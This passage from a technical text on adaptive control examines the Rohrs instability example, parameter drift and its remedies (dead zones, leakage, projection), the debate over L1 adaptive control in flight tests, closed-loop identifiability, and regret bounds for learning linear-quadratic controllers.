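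In a reply that the journal printed after the paper, Karl Johan Åström agreed that the simulated loops fail but thought that the infinite-gain argument missed part of the explanation. He argued that a constant command lets disturbances move the two gains along a curve, much as the estimates for the heated tank drifted, until the gains are too large for the real plant. In the runs with r = 2, the curve is the line kᵣ = k + 1/2. Averaged equations in Åström's *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (1984) support this account. With a sinusoidal command, the gains have a single resting point instead of a line, but the command's frequency determines whether that point is stable.

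Åström summed up his remedy as "don't fit a model to bad data". The command should vary slowly enough for the model to be accurate and strongly enough to outweigh high-frequency inputs and noise. If the designer cannot choose the command, the controller can monitor the excitation and either add a test signal or stop adapting when the data are poor.

Rohrs and colleagues trace the use of excitation to a 1982 paper by Brian Anderson. With sufficiently varied input, the errors in the ideal loop shrink exponentially, and such a loop tolerates some modelling error and disturbance. Rohrs and colleagues reply that it may tolerate extremely little. They add that their destabilising inputs count as exciting by the usual measure, because a constant plus a sinusoid, as in the first run, can determine three parameters and the controller has only two. So varied input is not enough, and it must also meet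 Åström's requirement on the frequency.

The proofs also do not imply that physical systems would probably become unstable. Known relative degree is a sufficient condition for stability, so when a plant violates it, the guarantee no longer applies, but the loop may still be stable. The run at 8 radians per second without a disturbance violates the condition and shows no instability. The simulations do establish that algorithms with correct stability proofs can fail on a plant with ordinary fast dynamics, under disturbances that no designer can rule out. Six chosen cases cannot establish how often this would happen in practice, which depends on the commands, the disturbances and how long the controller runs.

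Åström's explanation fits the constant-command runs well, and a designer can use it to decide what to change. But making the change requires control over the data, and nobody varies the command when a plant runs at a fixed set-point. An operator who does vary it may do so at the wrong frequency.

The two sides had already published together in June 1985, three months before the journal printed their exchange. Rohrs, Stein and Astrom (1985), in *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control*, show that an adaptive controller can be robust if it can sample the plant at a frequency below the one where the model becomes unreliable. They note that many successful applications do sample slowly. If a controller sampled the Rohrs plant every half-second, the transient from the fast poles would shrink to less than a thousandth of its size between samples, so the plant would look nearly first-order.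 Control would be slower, however, because the controller could not respond to anything that happened between two measurements.

### How much the plant may differ from the model

The *gap metric* extends this question to a whole class of plants. Two plants are close in this metric if a small relative change turns the set of input and output signals that one allows into the set that the other allows. The distance between a first-order plant and the same plant with two extra fast poles shrinks to zero as those poles get faster, even though the plants differ in order and relative degree. A controller's *robustness margin* is the distance within which the theory guarantees that every plant remains stable.

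In 1997, Tryphon Georgiou and Malcolm Smith applied this idea to the controller from the one-parameter stability proof, u = −kx with dk/dt = x². They found that this controller and a second adaptive controller both have zero margin. *Remarks on "Robustness analysis of nonlinear feedback systems"* (Georgiou and Smith, 2001) completed the proof, which relies on a constant input disturbance. However small the disturbance, k rises to infinity while x goes to zero, so k eventually exceeds any upper limit the plant places on it.

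French, Ilchmann and Ryan (2005), in *Robustness in the graph topology of a common adaptive controller*, obtained a positive result for the same controller under a different restriction on disturbances. Georgiou and Smith allowed any bounded disturbance, including one that lasts forever, whereas French and colleagues allowed only disturbances with finite *energy*, the integral of the square over all time. This excludes any nonzero constant disturbance. They proved that x still goes to zero and k settles if the real plant is close enough to the model and both the initial state and the disturbance energy are small enough. They also proved that large initial states or large disturbances can make the loop unstable.

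One of their examples shows why the starting point matters. They multiply the plant 1/(s − a) by (M − s)/(M + s), which adds lag without changing amplitudes. With k fixed, the loop is then stable only for k between a and M − a. With a = 5 and M = 100, the upper limit is 95. On the ideal plant, k levels off near 10 from the earlier start at x = 1 and k = 0, but would reach about 105 if x started at 100. The extra factor changes these figures somewhat, but the larger initial deviation still pushes k towards the unstable region, and k cannot decrease.

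Researchers later sought better guarantees. *Adaptive control and robustness in the gap metric* constructs adaptive controllers with non-zero margins, again for disturbances of finite energy. The margin may shrink as the disturbances or the uncertainty about the plant's parameters grow. In *A biased approach to nonlinear robust stability and performance*, French and Bian (2012) extended Georgiou and Smith's theory to bounds that include a constant term, and illustrated it with an adaptive controller.

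These one-gain results do not cover the command gain kᵣ in Rohrs's controller, but kᵣ has no effect in the run with r = 0. The reference model's output is also zero in that run, so the controller reduces to u = −ky with dk/dt = y². The constant disturbance of 3 has infinite energy, so the theorem of French and colleagues does not cover it. In the simulation, the output stayed at a nonzero error for a long time while k kept rising, until the loop became unstable.

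## Parameter drift under a constant disturbance and four ways to stop it

Rohrs's run with a constant disturbance ended in instability because the feedback gain never stopped rising. A smaller example lets us calculate the rise by hand and try remedies on it:

dx/dt = u + 1,  u = −k x,  dk/dt = x²

Here x is the deviation from the target, and the 1 is a constant disturbance, such as a steady wind. The proof for the ideal case assumed no such disturbance.

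If k were fixed, x would settle at 1/k, where the command −kx equals −1 and cancels the disturbance. Once k is well above 1, x settles much faster than k changes, so we can put x = 1/k into the update law. This gives dk/dt = 1/k², and therefore

k ≈ (3t)^(1/3)

The gain k passes 10 after 333 seconds and keeps rising forever, because the law raises k whenever x is nonzero and no finite k brings x to zero.

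On the ideal plant this does no harm. But suppose that the actuator responds through two lags of 0.1 seconds each. With k fixed, the free motions of the loop then solve

0.01 s³ + 0.2 s² + s + k = 0

Setting s = iω shows that the loop reaches the edge of instability at k = 20, where it oscillates at 10 radians per second. k drifts to that value after about 2,700 seconds, or 45 minutes. Until then the record looks excellent, because x shrinks from 0.1 to 0.05 as k rises from 10 to 20, while the command stays at −1. Once k passes 20, the oscillation makes it rise faster, unlike the burst in the heated tank, which corrected the estimates.

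For a disturbance of size d, the same calculation gives k³ ≈ 3d²t. With a disturbance of 0.1, k would take about three days to reach the border, so an hour of testing would not reveal the problem.

Even a disturbance that slowly fades to zero can make the gain grow without bound. Nguyen constructs one in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*. In his simulation, x has fallen to about 0.03 by time 5,000, while the size of the gain has reached nearly 190. The gain accumulates x², and x fades too slowly for that sum to stay finite.

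### Four changes to the update law

With a dead zone of 0.1, the update law becomes

dk/dt = x² if |x| > 0.1, and 0 otherwise

and k stops at 10, where x has come down to 0.1.

*Leakage*, also called sigma-modification, constantly pulls k back towards zero:

dk/dt = x² − 0.001 k

At rest the two terms balance, so 1/k² = 0.001 k and k is again 10. *Error-weighted leakage*, or e-modification, makes the pull proportional to the size of the deviation:

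dk/dt = x² − 0.01 |x| k

The balance is now at x = 0.01 k, which also gives k = 10. Nguyen credits leakage to a 1984 paper by Ioannou and Kokotovic, and the error-weighted form to a 1987 paper by Narendra and Annaswamy.

*Projection* leaves the law unchanged until k reaches a chosen cap, then blocks any further increase. With a cap of 15, k drifts for about 1,100 seconds and then stays at 15.

Three of these settings give the same result at a disturbance of 1, so testing at that level could not distinguish them. The table shows the results if the disturbance turns out to be twice as large.

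| Remedy | k and x at disturbance 1 | k and x at disturbance 2 | Disturbance that brings k to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | k rises forever | k rises forever | any |
| Dead zone, 0.1 | 10 and 0.10 | 20 and 0.10 | 2 |
| Leakage, 0.001 | 10 and 0.10 | 15.9 and 0.13 | 2.8 |
| Error-weighted leakage, 0.01 | 10 and 0.10 | 14.1 and 0.14 | 4 |
| Projection, cap 15 | 15 and 0.07 | 15 and 0.13 | none |

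With a dead zone, k rises as far as needed to hold the error at the threshold. The designer needs an upper bound on the disturbance and must set the threshold above one twentieth of that bound. Because the dead zone never lowers k, a gust of 5 lasting 100 seconds would permanently raise it from 10 to just past 20.

Leakage keeps k finite under any bounded disturbance, but the designer still needs to know the disturbance's bound to keep k below 20. Leakage also makes the controller forget. If the wind drops, k decays with a time constant of 1,000 seconds, and after 5,000 calm seconds it is about 0.07. When the wind returns, x rises above 1, ten times the error the same wind caused earlier, before k recovers. Error-weighted leakage avoids this because its pull on k vanishes along with the error, so k stays near 10 through the calm. But it allows the largest error in the table when the disturbance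 doubles.

With projection, the designer doesn't need to know a bound on the disturbance but must know a safe cap on the parameter. If the real limit were 12 instead of 20, a cap of 15 would let the parameter drift past it, though the system would seem safe for the first ten minutes.

None of the four methods brings x to zero, because a command of −kx can oppose the wind only if x is nonzero. An ordinary *proportional-integral* (PI) controller does better with fixed gains. It adds a term that accumulates the error over time, for instance u = −5x − 5∫x dt. The integral grows until it cancels the wind by itself, so x goes to zero, and the loop is stable with both lags. Adapting k was the wrong approach to this disturbance, a point that comes up again in the dispute over L1 control.

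### Leakage on an unstable plant

Leakage has a cost even when there is no disturbance. Take the unstable plant dx/dt = a x + u with the same controller and a leakage rate σ. The original law brings x to zero and leaves k somewhere above a. With leakage, k cannot stay there unless x² keeps replenishing it. The only stable resting points have k = a and

x = ±√(σa)

With a = 5 and σ = 0.001, x rests about 0.07 away from its target.

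Before x settles, it goes through bursts that can exceed its resting error. When the loop starts at x = 1 and k = 0, as in the first example of an adaptive loop, the gain quickly rises to about 10 and x collapses. For about 700 seconds, x stays too small to see while k leaks away. Then k falls below 5 and the loop becomes unstable. If noise has kept x from shrinking below one millionth, x takes about 70 more seconds to grow back to a visible size. It peaks near 0.35, five times its resting value, before k has risen enough to stop it. Further bursts follow every two or three minutes and shrink only over thousands of seconds.

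Hsu and Costa (1987), in *Bursting phenomena in continuous-time adaptive systems with a σ-modification*, reported that leakage alone can cause bursting. So a remedy for drift under a disturbance can introduce a failure that the original law did not have in the same plant without a disturbance. With error-weighted leakage, the run above ends without bursting, because the leakage weakens as x shrinks and leaves k near 10.

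If k instead leaked towards a prior guess k₀ above a, x would go to zero. But a designer who knows such a k₀ could use it as a fixed gain from the start.

### Projection and the Rohrs plant

Projection has the same problem, which is explicit in the theorem in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013). The theorem covers a first-order plant whose pole is unknown but lies within a known range, with unmodelled dynamics between the command and the plant. A single feedback gain adapts, and projection keeps it from crossing a cap by shrinking the update smoothly to zero in a thin layer below the cap.

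To suit the designer's model, the cap must exceed the largest possible size of the plant's pole plus the size of the reference model's pole. A controller with its gain fixed at the cap must also stabilise the real plant, including its fast dynamics, for every pole in the range. If both conditions hold and the boundary layer is thin enough, all signals stay bounded for any bounded command, even if the command is not persistently exciting.

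In the proof, the update rate grows roughly with the square of the error, so a large enough error drives the gain to the cap before the error can grow much further. At the cap, the loop behaves almost like a fixed linear system, which the second condition makes stable, so it pulls the state back. The gain can leave the cap region only once the error is small again. This removes the dependence on the starting point that French and colleagues found for the unmodified law.

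For the two-lag actuator above, Hussain and colleagues' formula gives the same upper limit of 20. They state that some cap meets the conditions for the Rohrs plant. If the designer knows only that the plant's slow pole lies between −1 and +1, their inequalities leave a comfortable range for the cap on Rohrs's gain k, between 2 and about 13. However, the theorem leaves out Rohrs's command gain and his disturbances, and it guarantees only that the error stays bounded, not that the error will be small.

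### Nguyen's modification

Nguyen, who works at NASA, multiplies the leakage by the square of the signal instead of by the error. He calls this the *optimal control modification*. In the running example it reads

dk/dt = x² − ν x² k = x² (1 − ν k)

so k heads for 1/ν whatever the size of the disturbance. With ν = 0.1, it approaches 10.

On the Rohrs plant he applies the modification to both gains and lets the adaptation gains go to infinity. The command then tends to

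u = 2 (yₘ − y)/ν

where yₘ is the reference model's output and y the plant's. This is a fixed linear controller with a feedback gain of 2/ν, so ordinary stability calculations apply. The fixed-gain limit of 17 translates into a minimum ν of 0.117, which is the value that Nguyen finds. He then chooses ν = 0.426, which sets the feedback gain to 4.7 and gives a phase margin of 45 degrees, meaning that the loop tolerates that much additional lag at its critical frequency. His simulation matches the calculation closely.

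The drawback is a steady error. In the limit, the output under a constant command settles at 4/(4 + ν) of the command, which is about 10% short for ν = 0.426 and 20% short for ν = 1. The phase margin at ν = 1 is about 78 degrees. The calculation uses the plant's complete transfer function, including the fast poles that the original designer did not know about.

Nguyen reports that both kinds of leakage also stabilise the Rohrs plant, but that designers have to find their settings by trial and error. He argues that his new law is more predictable. On a smaller unstable plant, where the output should settle at 1, it settled at 1.5 under his law, 1.28 under leakage and 1.00 under error-weighted leakage. When he doubled the command, the outputs were 3.0, 2.18 and 1.97. Only his law doubled its response exactly, but it was the least accurate in both runs.

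### L1 adaptive control in flight

*L1 adaptive control* lets the estimate move very fast but filters the command so that the fast movements do not reach the plant. Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues (2011), in *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems*, advertise "guaranteed robustness with fast adaptation", whereas most designers had accepted slow adaptation in exchange for robustness. The method is named after the mathematical norm in its stability condition.

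Xargay, Hovakimyan and colleagues (2010), in *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*, tested it on a small unmanned aircraft with a commercial autopilot. The adaptive controller sat outside the autopilot and adjusted the turn-rate command sent to it. With y as the measured turn rate, r as the desired one and u as the adjusted command, the equations are

dŷ/dt = −m ŷ + m (u + d̂)

dd̂/dt = −Γ (ŷ − y)

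u = r − C d̂

The first equation predicts the turn rate by treating the aircraft as the reference model plus an unknown disturbance d̂. The second corrects d̂ from the prediction error and uses projection to keep it within bounds. The third subtracts d̂ from the command after a low-pass filter C has removed its fast part. Xargay and colleagues set m to 1.5 radians per second, the filter's bandwidth to 0.6 radians per second and the adaptation gain Γ to 30,000.

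For comparison, they built a standard model-reference controller with four adapted parameters and gains between 2 and 10. They tuned both controllers to tolerate a delay of about 0.15 seconds. To recreate Rohrs's conditions, the onboard computer passed the measured turn rate through a second-order lag with a natural frequency of 1.5 radians per second and a damping ratio of 0.45. This lag is harsher than Rohrs's own fast poles because it falls inside the range of frequencies where the aircraft normally responds. With the lag in place, the output trailed the command by half a cycle at 1.6 radians per second.

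Xargay and colleagues first ran the autopilot hardware against a simulated aircraft. The standard controller tracked commands at 0.1 and 0.5 radians per second. At 1.0 it burst for about 20 seconds, with commands of up to 100 degrees per second in either direction, before its parameters jumped to values that worked. They think the aircraft would probably have been lost without the autopilot's internal limits. At 1.6 the parameters drifted and the loop became unstable.

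In flight, with a command at 1.6 radians per second, the results were as follows.

| Controller | Parameters | Tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | drifted slowly, commands beyond 100 degrees per second | lost |
| Standard, gains 1.5 times larger | drifted, then blew up at 110 s | lost |
| Error-weighted leakage | bounded | missed even the constant part of the command |
| L1 | bounded | followed the constant part, not the oscillation |

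In another flight, the L1 controller took over after the standard controller had gone unstable, and it stabilized the aircraft within about 1.5 seconds. The standard controller's parameters also diverged slowly in turbulence with no added lag, so the problem did not depend on the artificial dynamics. Xargay and colleagues show results only for error-weighted leakage, but they found that projection and ordinary leakage gave similar results. They acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the tracking with error-weighted leakage.

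Two further tests on the simulated aircraft show that a short trial can be misleading. One test added a lightly damped vibration at 10 radians per second and an oscillating disturbance at the same frequency. The standard controller recovered from the disturbance the first time but went unstable when the disturbance returned 20 seconds after being switched off. The other test locked the left aileron at −6 degrees. The standard controller recovered in about 20 seconds and tracked perfectly, then went unstable when the aileron was repaired. The L1 controller needed about 15 seconds to recover after the failure and another 15 after the repair. But the autopilot with no adaptive controller also recovered from the failure in about 20 seconds, so this test gives little evidence that the aircraft needed adaptation.

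### Is L1 control adaptive?

Some critics say that the L1 controller is robust because it is hardly adaptive. The argument of Ortega and Panteley, in *L1–“Adaptive” Control Always Converges to a Linear PI Control*, takes only a few lines for a plant with one state. Let the plant be dx/dt = a x + u and the desired behaviour dx/dt = −m x. The ideal command is θx with θ = −(a + m), which the designer cannot compute because a is unknown. L1 control uses an estimate θ̂ and a filter of bandwidth c:

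du/dt = −c (u − θ̂ x)

From the plant equation, u − θx equals dx/dt + m x. Substituting this gives

du/dt = −c (dx/dt + m x) + c (θ̂ − θ) x

The first term contains nothing unknown, and its integral over time is a PI controller with proportional gain c and integral gain cm. Adaptation enters only through the last term, which Ortega and Panteley prove goes to zero whenever the loop stays bounded. They also prove that if the PI controller alone does not stabilise the plant, the L1 controller does not either. In this example the PI controller is stable only if c exceeds a, so the designer again needs to know roughly how unstable the plant is.

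Their proof assumes that the controller measures the full state, which the aircraft controller did not. But we can check the aircraft controller directly. Apart from the projection bounds, all three of its equations are linear with constant coefficients. With Γ at 30,000, the predictor follows the measurement almost perfectly at any frequency that matters for the aircraft, and eliminating ŷ and d̂ leaves

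u = r + 0.6 ∫(r − y) dt − 0.4 y

This is a PI controller with modest gains, and it does not depend on Γ. It accounts for the flight results. Its integral term makes the aircraft follow the constant part of the command, it has no drifting gains to destabilise the loop, and it reacts too slowly to track an oscillation at 1.6 radians per second. Xargay and colleagues did not fly a fixed PI controller for comparison, so we cannot tell from their tests whether fast adaptation contributed anything.

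*Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control* (2014) adds that the reported applications seem to involve constant disturbances and constant commands, conditions under which a PI controller is known to work. *What is L1 adaptive control* calls published comparisons that favour L1 control misleading because they do not show which part of the design causes the improvement. Ioannou, Annaswamy and colleagues (2014), in *L1-Adaptive Control*, analysed a simple plant and found that adding the filter worsens the scheme's bounds on performance and robustness. They also warn that very high adaptation gains reduce robustness to unmodelled dynamics and make the equations *stiff* (mixing very fast and slow motions), which can cause numerical instability in the flight computer.

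The L1 group at the University of Illinois called the theoretical claims in this last paper "plainly wrong" and published rebuttals to it and to an earlier paper by Ortega and Panteley. The group gives a more substantive answer in the university's *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control*. It agrees that, for a linear plant with known parameters and an unknown disturbance, one can derive the L1 structure from a PI controller by integrating the prediction error instead of the tracking error and adding a low-pass filter. It argues that this difference is real because raising a PI controller's integral gain reduces robustness, whereas in L1 control the filter sets the robustness and the integrator can run as fast as the processor allows, which helps against rapidly changing uncertainties.

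*Voltage Control of DC Islanded Microgrids* (2018), which applies L1 control to small power networks, argues that critics of the method misread where the filter acts and that designers can remedy the stiffness. It concedes that large adaptation gains can make the control software's equation solvers fail.

The mathematics favours the critics for the controller that flew, because it can respond to a new disturbance no faster than its filter permits, and the filter was slow. The group's answer is stronger when the plant changes quickly and the controller adapts several parameters, because the term that Ortega and Panteley discard goes to zero only eventually and may matter in the meantime. The two sides also disagree less about the word "adaptive" than their tone suggests. In *Comparison of architectures and robustness of model reference adaptive controllers* (2014), Kharisov, Hovakimyan (one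 of the inventors of L1 control) and Åström analyse a special case in which the closed loop is linear, and remark that "adaptive" may not be the right name for such controllers.

Either way, the designer still has to choose the filter. The University of Illinois group lists this choice as the theory's open question because no simple procedure finds the best compromise between performance and robustness. A filter with a wider bandwidth rejects disturbances faster but tolerates less unmodelled lag, so choosing well requires some knowledge of how much the real plant differs from the model.

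## Poor first estimates and data shaped by the controller itself

A controller can fail even when its model has the right form and no disturbance or delay interferes, if its first estimates are poor. Consider a plant that a computer controls in steps:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t)

with a = 1.5 and b = 1. Without control, a deviation x grows by half at each step. The command u = −(a/b)x would remove it in one step, so the right gain is 1.5. Suppose the controller starts with the estimates a = 1.5 and b = 0.5. By certainty equivalence it applies u = −3x, twice the right command. The next state is 1.5x − 3x = −1.5x, so the deviation still grows by half at each step and now also changes sign. After ten steps it is 58 times as large.

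### What a fixed gain reveals

The estimates predicted a next state of zero, so the first measurement shows they are wrong. But while the gain stays at 3, the next state is always (a − 3b)x. The data therefore determine only a − 3b, which is −1.5, however many steps the computer records. The table lists some pairs of a and b that fit these data perfectly.

| a | b | Recommended gain a/b | Next state of the true plant |
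|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 0.25 | −3 | 4.5x |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5x |
| 1.35 | 0.95 | 1.42 | 0.08x |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5x |

A controller designed for the pair (0, 0.5) applies no control, which also leaves the system unstable. This pair is consistent with the data, so the pair the controller uses next depends on the update law. An estimator that moves from its old estimates to the nearest pair that fits the data will reach (1.35, 0.95), and its next gain will be almost right. An estimator that keeps b = 0.5 and corrects only a will reach (0, 0.5).

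If this second estimator uses only the latest measurement, it never recovers. At gain 0 it finds a = 1.5 and returns to gain 3, which sends it back to gain 0, and the cycle repeats. The deviation grows by half at every step, although each new estimate fits the latest measurement exactly. In the heated tank, a fixed b that was wrong by a factor of two only changed the loop's speed, but here it keeps the loop unstable. With least squares over all past data, the deviation would peak at 2.25 times its starting value and then decay, and the gain would settle near 1.4.

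*Closed-loop identifiability* concerns which parameters an engineer can determine from data recorded under feedback. Here, data from two different gains are enough to determine both a and b. Gain 3 gives a − 3b = −1.5 and gain 0 gives a = 1.5, so b = 1. This requires the estimator to keep the data from the old gain and the plant to stay the same in between.

The computer can estimate a and b separately, without changing the gain, by adding noise to its input. If it applies u = −3x + v, where v is a random signal that it records, the next state contains the term bv, and the computer can work out b because it knows v. When the plant has noise of its own, the typical error in b after N steps is the size of that noise divided by the size of v and by √N. A test signal one tenth as large as the plant's noise therefore takes about 10,000 steps to determine b to within 0.1.

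*Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) gives the general form of the problem. If a plant with matrices A and B runs under the command u = Kx, adding any matrix Δ to B and subtracting ΔK from A leaves A + BK unchanged, so the data are unchanged too. For a plant with 12 states and 4 commands, this means the data cannot determine 48 independent combinations of the 192 unknown entries in A and B.

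### A wrong gain that confirms itself

Wrong estimates can also persist in a stable loop. Designers usually want to limit the commands as well as the deviations. In *linear-quadratic* control, the plant is linear and each step has a quadratic cost, such as x² + u². For the plant above, with random noise added at each step, the gain with the lowest average cost is 1.09.

Now suppose the estimates are a = 0.95 and b = 0.21. The best gain for those values is 0.70, and with it they predict that each state will be 0.8 times the last one, plus noise. On the true plant, the multiplier is 1.5 − 0.70, which is also 0.8. Because the measurements match the prediction, they don't correct the estimates, and the average cost stays 57% above the minimum. A predictor retrained on people who react to its predictions can settle at a similar point.

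This difficulty has been known since the 1980s. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) cites a 1985 paper by Lin and colleagues, who argued that certainty equivalence can miss the optimal controller for costs other than output variance. It also cites Polderman, who found in 1986 that adaptive linear-quadratic controllers generally need the true parameters to reach the optimum.

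### Caution against probing

The opening example also shows why the probing and the caution in Feldbaum's dual control conflict. Let a = 1.5 be known, and let b be uncertain, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation s. The gain that minimises the expected square of the next state is

k = (1.5 × 0.5) / (0.5² + s²)

With s = 0 this is the certainty-equivalent gain of 3. With s = 0.5 it falls to 1.5, which happens to be right for the true plant. With s = 1.5 it falls to 0.3, and the state grows by 20% at each step. Each step provides information about b in proportion to u², so from the same state a gain of 3 provides a hundred times as much as a gain of 0.3. The cautious controller avoids a large mistake, but its estimate of b stays uncertain for longer, which keeps the gain low while the state grows.

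A full solution would weigh how much each possible command worsens performance now against how much the information it yields would improve all later commands. Annaswamy and Fradkov call finding the right mix of probing and caution a huge challenge and the grand goal of adaptive control. Most designs with proven learning rates are simpler. They compute the certainty-equivalent command, add a test signal that fades over time, and rely on a controller known to be stable until the estimates are good enough.

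### A model that is good enough for one controller only

Many engineers avoid continuous adaptation and instead use *iterative identification and redesign*. They run the plant under the current controller, fit a model to the data, design a better controller for that model, install it and repeat the process. Brian Anderson's 2005 paper on the failures of adaptive control includes an example in which the model fits well but the redesign still goes wrong.

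The model is 1/(s + 1), and the plant that matches his plots is 1/((s + 1)(0.1s + 1)), which adds a lag of 0.1 seconds. Without feedback, their step responses never differ by more than 8% of the final value. With the feedback u = 100(r − y), the model predicts a smooth response with a time constant of 0.01 seconds, but the plant overshoots by 58% and oscillates about five times per second. Another lag of 0.013 seconds, which would be almost invisible without feedback, would make the feedback loop unstable.

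Two systems that behave very differently without feedback can also behave alike with it. After a step input, the output of 1/(s + 1) settles while that of 1/(s − 1) grows without limit, but under feedback with a gain of 100 the two respond almost identically. So an engineer can judge a model only together with the controller that will use it, and data collected under the old controller may be of little help in predicting how the new one will perform.

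Raising the gain in stages, and so widening the loop's bandwidth step by step, exposes the missing lag before it does harm.

| Gain | Time constant of the model's loop | Overshoot of the model | Overshoot of the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 s | none | none |
| 5 | 0.17 s | none | 4% |
| 10 | 0.09 s | none | 14% |
| 100 | 0.01 s | none | 58% |

At gain 10 the overshoot is still mild, but no first-order model can produce it. The engineer can now add a second lag to the model and redesign the controller. But every stage requires a new experiment, and meanwhile the plant runs more slowly than the owner wants.

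The stages may also show that the goal cannot be met. Above a gain of about 2, the oscillations of this plant die out with a time constant of 0.18 seconds, whatever the gain. If the specification requires 0.01 seconds, an algorithm that keeps raising the gain only makes the oscillation larger and faster. The algorithm needs a way to stop and alert the operator that this type of controller cannot meet the specification.

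### Tests before a switch

An engineer can test a new controller on paper against every plant that fits the data. In the opening example, the data at gain 3 give a = 3b − 1.5, so a new gain k would multiply the state by (3 − k)b − 1.5. If the engineer also knows that b lies between 0.5 and 1.5, any k between 1.33 and 2 keeps this factor between −1 and 1 for every possible b. Such a gain is safe even though a and b are unknown. The gain of 0 chosen for the pair (0, 0.5) fails the test. The test requires prior knowledge about b, and no gain passes if the largest possible b is five or more times the smallest.

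Small changes to the controller need less analysis if the loop is already stable. For example, if the current loop multiplies the state by 0.8 and b is at most 1.5, any gain change smaller than 0.13 keeps it stable. But a small change provides little information about b, because the information grows with the square of the change.

Simchowitz and Foster derive a test for plants with many states that uses the estimates and a bound on their error to check whether the certainty-equivalent controller will stabilise the true plant. *Learning Stabilizing Controllers for Unstable Linear Quadratic Regulators from a Single Trajectory* (2020) treats unstable plants that cannot be reset after a failed trial. Its method designs a controller to stabilise every plant in an ellipsoid around the estimates.

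A supervisor program can also keep several models, each with its own controller, and use the controller whose model has recently predicted best. At gain 3, the models (1.5, 1) and (0, 0.5) predict equally well. If the supervisor picks the wrong one, it switches control off, the state grows by half once more, and the next measurement eliminates that model. With noise, the supervisor has to wait longer to tell the models apart. Switching too often can also destabilise a plant that each controller alone would stabilise.

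### The price of learning with a stable start

For linear-quadratic control, regret usually means the total cost over T steps minus T times the average cost of the best linear controller for the true plant. Simchowitz and Foster assume a constant linear plant, full state measurement, Gaussian noise that is independent from step to step, and a stabilising gain supplied by the designer. Their algorithm works in periods that double in length. In each period, it applies the certainty-equivalent gain and adds random noise to the commands, reducing this added noise from one period to the next. For n states and m commands, its regret grows as √(m²nT), apart from logarithmic factors.

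A short calculation, with all constants set to 1, shows where the square root of T comes from. Test noise of variance s² adds s² to the cost of each step, or s²T over T steps. With this noise, the estimates of the parameters that the feedback hides have a squared error of about 1/(s²T). Near the optimum, the extra cost per step is proportional to this squared error, so acting on the estimates for T steps adds about 1/s². The sum s²T + 1/s² is smallest at s² = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T. Over 10,000 steps that is 200, or 0.02 per step, and over a million steps it is 2,000, or 0.002 per step.

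Simchowitz and Foster also prove that no algorithm can do better in general. Almost any plant has others close to it that look the same under its optimal controller but need a different one. An algorithm must depart from the optimal gain to tell them apart, and these departures add at least √(m²nT) to the regret, again apart from constants and logarithms. This result refuted a conjecture that logarithmic regret was possible. It also means that elaborate probing cannot make regret grow more slowly with T, n and m than plain random noise does.

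The constants can be large, however. The upper bound grows with the 5.5th power of the total penalty the optimal controller incurs while correcting the worst deviation of unit size. If that penalty is ten times larger, the bound is about 300,000 times larger, although the actual regret may be far below it.

Later papers refine the result under similar starting conditions. *Finite Sample Analyses for Continuous-time Linear Systems* (2025) removes a logarithmic factor from the expected regret for continuous-time plants, again with a stabilising controller known in advance. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (Bartos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces random noise with optimism, which favours parameter values that are still plausible and would give a low cost. The method achieves sublinear regret if the designer starts with a set of parameters known to contain the true ones. Otherwise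 it needs a warm-up phase to find a rough model and an initial stabilising controller.

### Starting without a stabilising controller

Chen and Hazan (2020), in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, drop the assumption of a stable start and let an adversary choose the disturbances, within a known bound. They still assume a linear plant, a fully measured state, commands that can steer every part of that state, and known limits on the plant's parameters. For quadratic costs, the controller's regret against the best controller in hindsight from a reference class grows as √T, plus a start-up term that is exponential in the size of the system.

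The start-up cost is unavoidable in the worst case. Chen and Hazan prove this with the plant x(t+1) = Ax(t) + u(t), where A is a large random matrix. A controller that knew A would apply u = −Ax and bring the state to zero in one step. One that doesn't know A learns at each step how A acts on at most two new directions, those of the current state and the current command. With high probability, the squared size of the state's component in unexplored directions at least doubles at each step. With 160 state variables, the cost after 20 steps is at least about 500,000, compared with about 41 for the controller that knew A. The argument doesn't depend on noise. But this plant is violently unstable in nearly every direction, while most machines have only a few unstable motions.

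Their algorithm distinguishes the plant's response from the disturbances by sending test commands so large that everything else is negligible. With the constants in their proof, the first test command for the one-state plant above would be roughly 10²⁰ times the largest disturbance. These constants are deliberately conservative, but no actuator could deliver a command close to that size, and no real plant stays linear over that range. Chen and Hazan leave open whether an algorithm could reach the same regret without exponentially large commands.

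*Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (Fisher and Annaswamy, 2025) achieves √T regret, up to logarithmic factors, without needing a stabilising controller to start with. The method requires known bounds on the parameters, which in common cases include the sign of each command's effect. It also requires *matched uncertainties*, meaning that the designer knows a stable target behaviour and that the commands can correct every unknown departure from it. A fast inner loop uses direct adaptation to make the plant follow the target. A slower outer loop estimates the parameters and moves the target towards the optimal closed loop, but only after enough new information has arrived in every direction.

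The inner loop is stable without a probing signal, so an operator can switch probing off at any time and lose only the convergence to the optimum. The probing signal consists of fading sinusoids rather than random noise, because noise would contain high frequencies that could excite unmodelled dynamics.

In simulations of a slightly unstable plant, with 1,000 trials per method, this controller matched ordinary certainty equivalence when the first gains were stabilising. When they were not, the other methods also stabilised the plant eventually, but only after large initial costs. The result is consistent with Chen and Hazan, even though their random plant also satisfies the matching condition, because the √T rate describes growth over long runs and its constant factor can include an exponential start-up cost.

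### When hidden errors are harmless

The √T limit does not apply to some problems. The opening example has no penalty on the command, so the right gain is a/b. Once the controller applies a gain of 1.5, the data show only that a = 1.5b. Every pair with that ratio gives a gain of 1.5, so the remaining error in a and b cannot affect control. In the heated tank, by contrast, an error in the common scale of the two parameters could lead to bursting. With a penalty on u², the scale also affects control, as it did when the gain stayed at 0.70.

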